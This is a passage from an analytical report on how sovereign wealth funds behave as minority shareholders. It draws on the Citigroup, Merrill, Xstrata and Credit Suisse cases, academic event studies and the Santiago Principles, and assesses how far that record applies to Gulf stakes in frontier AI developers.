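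Singapore's GIC, now a shareholder in Anthropic, did much better. In January 2008 it bought $6.88 billion of Citigroup preferred shares that it could convert into ordinary shares at about $26 each. A year later Citigroup urgently needed its preferred shareholders to convert, because regulators and investors wanted the bank to have more ordinary equity. GIC agreed to convert at $3.25 a share, and by September 2009 it had sold part of its stake and reported a profit of $1.6 billion.

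GIC had no seat on Citigroup's board either. It got a better price than ADIA because Citigroup still needed GIC's consent, while ADIA's contract already obliged it to take the shares.

Price terms could also give a minority investor a claim on a company's next fundraising. Singapore's Temasek bought shares in the investment bank Merrill Lynch at $48 in December 2007, and Merrill had to compensate it if the bank sold shares more cheaply within a year. Merrill sold shares at $22.50 the following July and owed Temasek $2.5 billion, which Temasek put towards buying more shares. The clause made raising money much more expensive for Merrill when the bank badly needed it, even though it did not concern votes or management.

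### What the studies found

Most research on sovereign funds starts with share prices. An event study measures how much a company's share price moved around an announcement, beyond what the wider market's movement would predict. If investors expect the new shareholder to improve the company, the price should rise.

#### Passive or active

Kotter and Lel (2008), in *Friends or Foes*, examined 163 announcements of sovereign investments and found that the target companies' shares rose by an average of 2.1 percent more than expected over two days. The companies' profitability, growth and governance did not change significantly over the next three years, compared with a control group. The published version, *Friends or foes* (2011), examined 417 investments and also concluded that sovereign funds resemble passive institutional investors.

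Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments*. They studied 227 purchases and 45 sales, and found that slightly more than half of the companies had at least one event suggesting that the fund was monitoring or influencing them.

Kotter and Lel looked for changes in a company's results and governance. Dewenter and colleagues also counted favourable decisions by the fund's government and the company's business dealings with others in the fund's portfolio, according to *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Target Firms* (Del Giudice, Marinelli and Vitali, 2014). These business dealings were the most common kind of activity and occurred at 35.3 percent of the companies. A fund could therefore leave managers alone, as Kotter and Lel found, and still bring the company customers, partners and help from the fund's government.

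The 35.3 percent figure does not show how many of these dealings the investment caused, since large companies often do business with state-owned firms anyway. The funds in this sample also sought an average of 27.5 percent of a company, far more than any sovereign fund is known to own of a frontier developer.

#### The discount

Shares tend to rise when private institutions invest, so a rise after a sovereign fund invests is weak evidence about sovereign funds in particular. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) therefore compared 1,018 sovereign investments in listed companies between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial firms. Shares rose by an average of 0.84 percent over three days when a sovereign fund invested and by 4.82 percent when a private firm did.

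Most of that gap arose because the sovereign funds bought into different companies, which were generally larger and more profitable. After adjusting for differences between the companies and the deals, the researchers still found a discount of 1.31 percentage points, worth more than $60 million for an average investment.

The researchers considered whether the discount arose because funds were too passive to supervise managers or because they pushed companies to serve political goals. The first explanation predicts the largest discount where a fund has a small stake and no director, and the second where a fund has more power. They found larger discounts when funds appointed directors and when politically controlled funds bought larger stakes, and concluded that investors feared interference.

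Three of the same researchers had earlier argued the opposite in *Quiet Leviathans* (Bortolotti, Fotak and colleagues, 2010), which studied 802 investments by 18 funds. According to Del Giudice and colleagues, that study supported the view that sovereign funds are passive abroad, because the funds did not ask for board seats or interfere with management. The later paper added the comparison with private buyers and the tests that separate passivity from politics.

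The 2015 results are less worrying for foreign stakes than the headline discount suggests. In one of the main regressions, the discount was 5.28 percentage points when a fund invested in its own country but only 0.54 points when it invested abroad. This gap makes sense if governments find it easier to pressure companies at home. *Taming Leviathan*, by Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, also found a larger discount for domestic investments. It found a larger discount for funds from non-democratic countries too, which is less reassuring about Gulf funds.

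The evidence on later performance is also weaker than it looks. Two years after a sovereign investment, companies' return on assets had fallen by 7 percentage points relative to matched companies with private investors. Only 1.1 points of that gap came from a decline at the sovereign funds' companies, and the rest came from an unusually large improvement in the other group. By the third year the gap had shrunk to 2.6 points and was only marginally significant.

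A share price also does not directly measure influence. Investors may mark down a company's shares because they expect a government to interfere, even if it never does.

#### The funds now investing in AI

The 2015 study includes several funds that now own AI shares or helped create a fund that does. Its political index runs from 0 to 3, with higher scores for funds whose managers are less independent of their government. The scores come from a 2008 survey of the funds' governance.

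| Fund | Investments in the sample | Average stake bought | Investments with a board seat | Political index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QIA | 66 | 11.0 percent | 9.9 percent | 3 |
| Mubadala | 16 | 33.8 percent | None | 2.5 |
| Temasek | 196 | 19.1 percent | 5.9 percent | 1 |
| GIC | 102 | 7.0 percent | 3.7 percent | 1 |
| Norway's fund, for comparison | 402 | 0.3 percent | None | 0 |

Sovereign funds took board seats in 6.7 percent of their foreign investments, while comparable private investors did so in 29.5 percent of theirs. The absence of known Gulf directors at frontier developers is therefore normal for sovereign funds and not necessarily a concession to American regulators.

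Mubadala took no board seats despite buying very large stakes, but Bortolotti and colleagues argue that it still influenced at least one company. In 2009 Mubadala announced that it owned about 0.6 percent of General Electric and intended to buy more. The next year the two companies opened a finance business in Abu Dhabi, committing equal capital. The researchers consider the business a favour in return for Mubadala's investment, because it served Abu Dhabi's plan to develop a financial industry and a rating agency later judged it weak. General Electric may instead have misjudged a commercial opportunity. Still, the case resembles the present AI investments more closely than most of the sample does, because it involves one of MGX's founders, a stake of under 1 percent and a project in Abu Dhabi.

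#### Passivity as a problem in itself

Other research is mixed on whether sovereign investors help or harm companies. Fernandes (2014) found that companies had better monitoring, expanded abroad and raised more capital after large sovereign investments. Del Giudice and colleagues examined 507 deals and found better operating performance at companies with more connections to a fund's other investments. Performance was also better when a politician ran the fund, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that political control mainly does damage. A government that can divert a company's resources can also be a generous customer.

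*The corporate governance consequences of small shareholdings* (Chen, El Ghoul and colleagues, 2022) compared the governance scores of listed companies from 43 countries before and after a sovereign fund from abroad invested in them, using investments made between 2002 and 2015. The scores fell by an average of 3.4 percent, but only small stakes had this effect. Companies also manipulated their reported earnings more and invested less efficiently.

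They attribute the fall to managers taking advantage of shareholders who do not supervise them. Passive terms could therefore make a developer's managers less accountable even if the terms completely prevented the foreign state from influencing the company. The effect is probably small at Anthropic and SpaceX, where the people in control can already outvote an active shareholder. The average fall was also modest, so a well-supervised company might not notice it.

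### Qatar at Xstrata and the Saudis at Credit Suisse

Two later cases show minority shareholders with ties to Gulf states affecting very large companies that they did not run.

#### A vote that counted

In 2012 the commodity trader Glencore wanted to merge with the mining company Xstrata. It already owned about 34 percent of Xstrata but could not vote those shares on the deal. The merger needed 75 percent of the votes cast by the other shareholders, so a quarter of those votes could block it.

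Qatar Holding, an arm of the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), built up a stake of about 12 percent in Xstrata. This gave it 18 percent of the shares allowed to vote on Xstrata's merger with Glencore, enough to block the merger alone if fewer than about 73 percent of those shares were voted. Glencore had offered 2.8 Glencore shares for each Xstrata share. Qatar Holding demanded 3.25 and eventually accepted 3.05, which gave every other Xstrata shareholder 9 percent more Glencore shares than the original offer. Qatar Holding abstained on about £140 million of retention bonuses for Xstrata's managers, and the other shareholders voted the bonuses down.

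Del Giudice and colleagues cite the case as a notable example of sovereign funds becoming more active. Qatar's power came from its vote and the unusual threshold, and it used that power to get a better price. An aggressive hedge fund would probably have done the same. But the case shows that a fund can be quiet for years and then use its votes when a decision makes them valuable.

#### A refusal that caused a panic

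In late 2022 Saudi National Bank invested about 1.4 billion Swiss francs in the struggling bank Credit Suisse and became its largest shareholder, with 9.9 percent. Saudi National Bank is a commercial bank, but PIF owns 37 percent of it.

On 15 March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, a television interviewer asked Ammar Al Khudairy, the chairman of Saudi National Bank, whether the bank would put more money into Credit Suisse if needed. "Absolutely not," he replied, explaining that owning more than 10 percent would bring extra regulation. He also said he was happy with Credit Suisse's recovery plan, but investors reacted mostly to the refusal. Credit Suisse's shares fell by 24 percent that day, and by the end of the weekend the Swiss authorities had arranged for its rival UBS to buy it for 3 billion francs.

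Al Khudairy's refusal set off a crisis by accident, so it does not prove a funder's power. He asked Credit Suisse for nothing, and the panic destroyed about four-fifths of what his bank had invested. He resigned within two weeks. Credit Suisse was also very weak already, since customers had withdrawn about 110 billion francs in the last three months of 2022.

Limits that prevent a state from gaining control of a company can also prevent it from helping in an emergency. A rule meant to keep shareholdings small contributed to Credit Suisse's collapse, because Saudi National Bank cited the 10 percent threshold as its reason for refusing to invest more. ADIA's stake in Citigroup was capped at 4.9 percent, so when the bank needed more money two months after ADIA invested, it had to look largely to other investors.

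GIC's negotiation with Citigroup is a better example of the power to withhold money or consent. GIC could refuse something the bank needed, and it got much better terms for providing it. At Credit Suisse the investor refused but did not bargain, and at Xstrata the investor's power came from its votes.

### The Santiago Principles

The political alarm over the 2007 and 2008 investments also led the funds to adopt a code of conduct. In March 2008 the US Treasury agreed a short set of principles with Singapore and Abu Dhabi. The first was that sovereign funds should invest "solely on commercial grounds" and not to advance their governments' geopolitical goals. That October a larger group of countries, with help from the International Monetary Fund, published the Santiago Principles. Qatar, Singapore and the UAE took part in the drafting, and Saudi Arabia attended as an observer.

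The code has 24 principles, and compliance is voluntary. Several bear directly on passive stakes:

- A fund's managers should carry out its strategy independently.
- A fund should invest for financial return, and publicly disclose any other considerations that affect its decisions.
- A fund should disclose its general approach to voting its shares, and use its ownership rights to protect the financial value of its investments.
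- A fund should not use privileged information or improper influence from its government when competing with private companies.

The rule on other considerations matters for MGX because Abu Dhabi also wants to develop an AI industry at home. The code allows a fund to have that purpose in addition to earning a return, as long as the fund states it openly.

The principle on privileged information covers only what a government passes to its fund. Governments worried about AI secrets are more concerned about what a fund passes to its government, which the principle does not address. Its drafters were thinking mainly of unfair competition in financial markets.

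#### Evidence on compliance

The funds' association promotes the code and publishes its members' self-assessments, but nobody can punish a fund for breaking it. Independent evidence is limited. In 2008, the economist Edwin Truman scored funds on their governance, including whether managers or the government made investment decisions. Follow-up work in 2011 found little change in the scores on political independence, according to Bortolotti and colleagues. One score had improved slightly, possibly because the funds were describing themselves more favourably.

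Three years is a short time to judge a code, but later evidence is not much more encouraging. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research organisation, concluded that the available data still gave only a fragmented view of sovereign funds. In its case studies, it found weaknesses in governance and regulation that could let some funds become channels for corruption and money laundering. This evidence is more about the funds' openness than about whether they follow each principle.

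The code may still have some effect because a fund that has publicly promised to invest commercially has a reputation to lose. But the promise is hard to test, since if MGX buys a developer's shares and they rise, the purchase looks commercial whatever else Abu Dhabi hoped to gain from it.

### How far the record applies to AI developers

Technology companies received only 64 of the 1,018 sovereign investments in the 2015 study, and financial companies received 301. The median stake was 1.2 percent, close in size to those in AI, but only because Norway's fund made so many tiny purchases; without Norway, it was 7.8 percent. There is very little evidence about small Gulf stakes in fast-growing American technology companies.

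The Xstrata case is a poor guide to Anthropic and SpaceX because their founders have control. Qatar could bargain because Glencore's votes did not count, which left the merger decision to the remaining shareholders. Bortolotti and colleagues found that the market reacted better to investments by politically controlled funds when insiders and other large holders owned more of the company. The effect was small, but it fits the idea that a strong existing owner restrains a state investor.

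The 2008 bank deals are relevant mainly to a developer that is short of money. Kotter and Lel found that sovereign funds preferred large companies in financial difficulty. Citigroup and Merrill were extreme examples. Anthropic had eager investors when it raised money in 2026, so GIC could not have bargained as it had with Citigroup. A developer whose growth stalled while its computing bills kept rising would be closer to Citigroup's position in 2009.

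A collapse like Credit Suisse's is less likely at an AI developer, because a developer has no depositors who can withdraw their money in a few days. If MGX announced that it would not join OpenAI's next round, other investors might hesitate and suppliers might ask for payment in advance. That would hurt OpenAI, but it would probably have weeks or months to find other money.

Rapid growth also makes the studies' methods hard to use. Anthropic's valuation rose sixfold between September 2025 and November 2026, so a discount of about 1 percent would be impossible to detect. OpenAI's shares have no daily price to study.

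After a state invested in a company, the two tended to do more business together, as at Blackstone and General Electric. Of the patterns in earlier sovereign investments, this one applies best to frontier AI companies. OpenAI's new agreements with Abu Dhabi fit it closely, though, as in the earlier cases, it is unclear whether the investment led to the business.

The record is least useful for judging whether a fund will pass technical secrets to its government. These studies measured share prices, profits, board seats, governance scores and business deals, but not leaks of this kind. Banks and mining companies have fewer secrets than AI companies that a foreign state could copy and use, so researchers had less reason to look. Share prices would not necessarily reveal a leak of model weights, because investors cannot react to a leak they don't know about.
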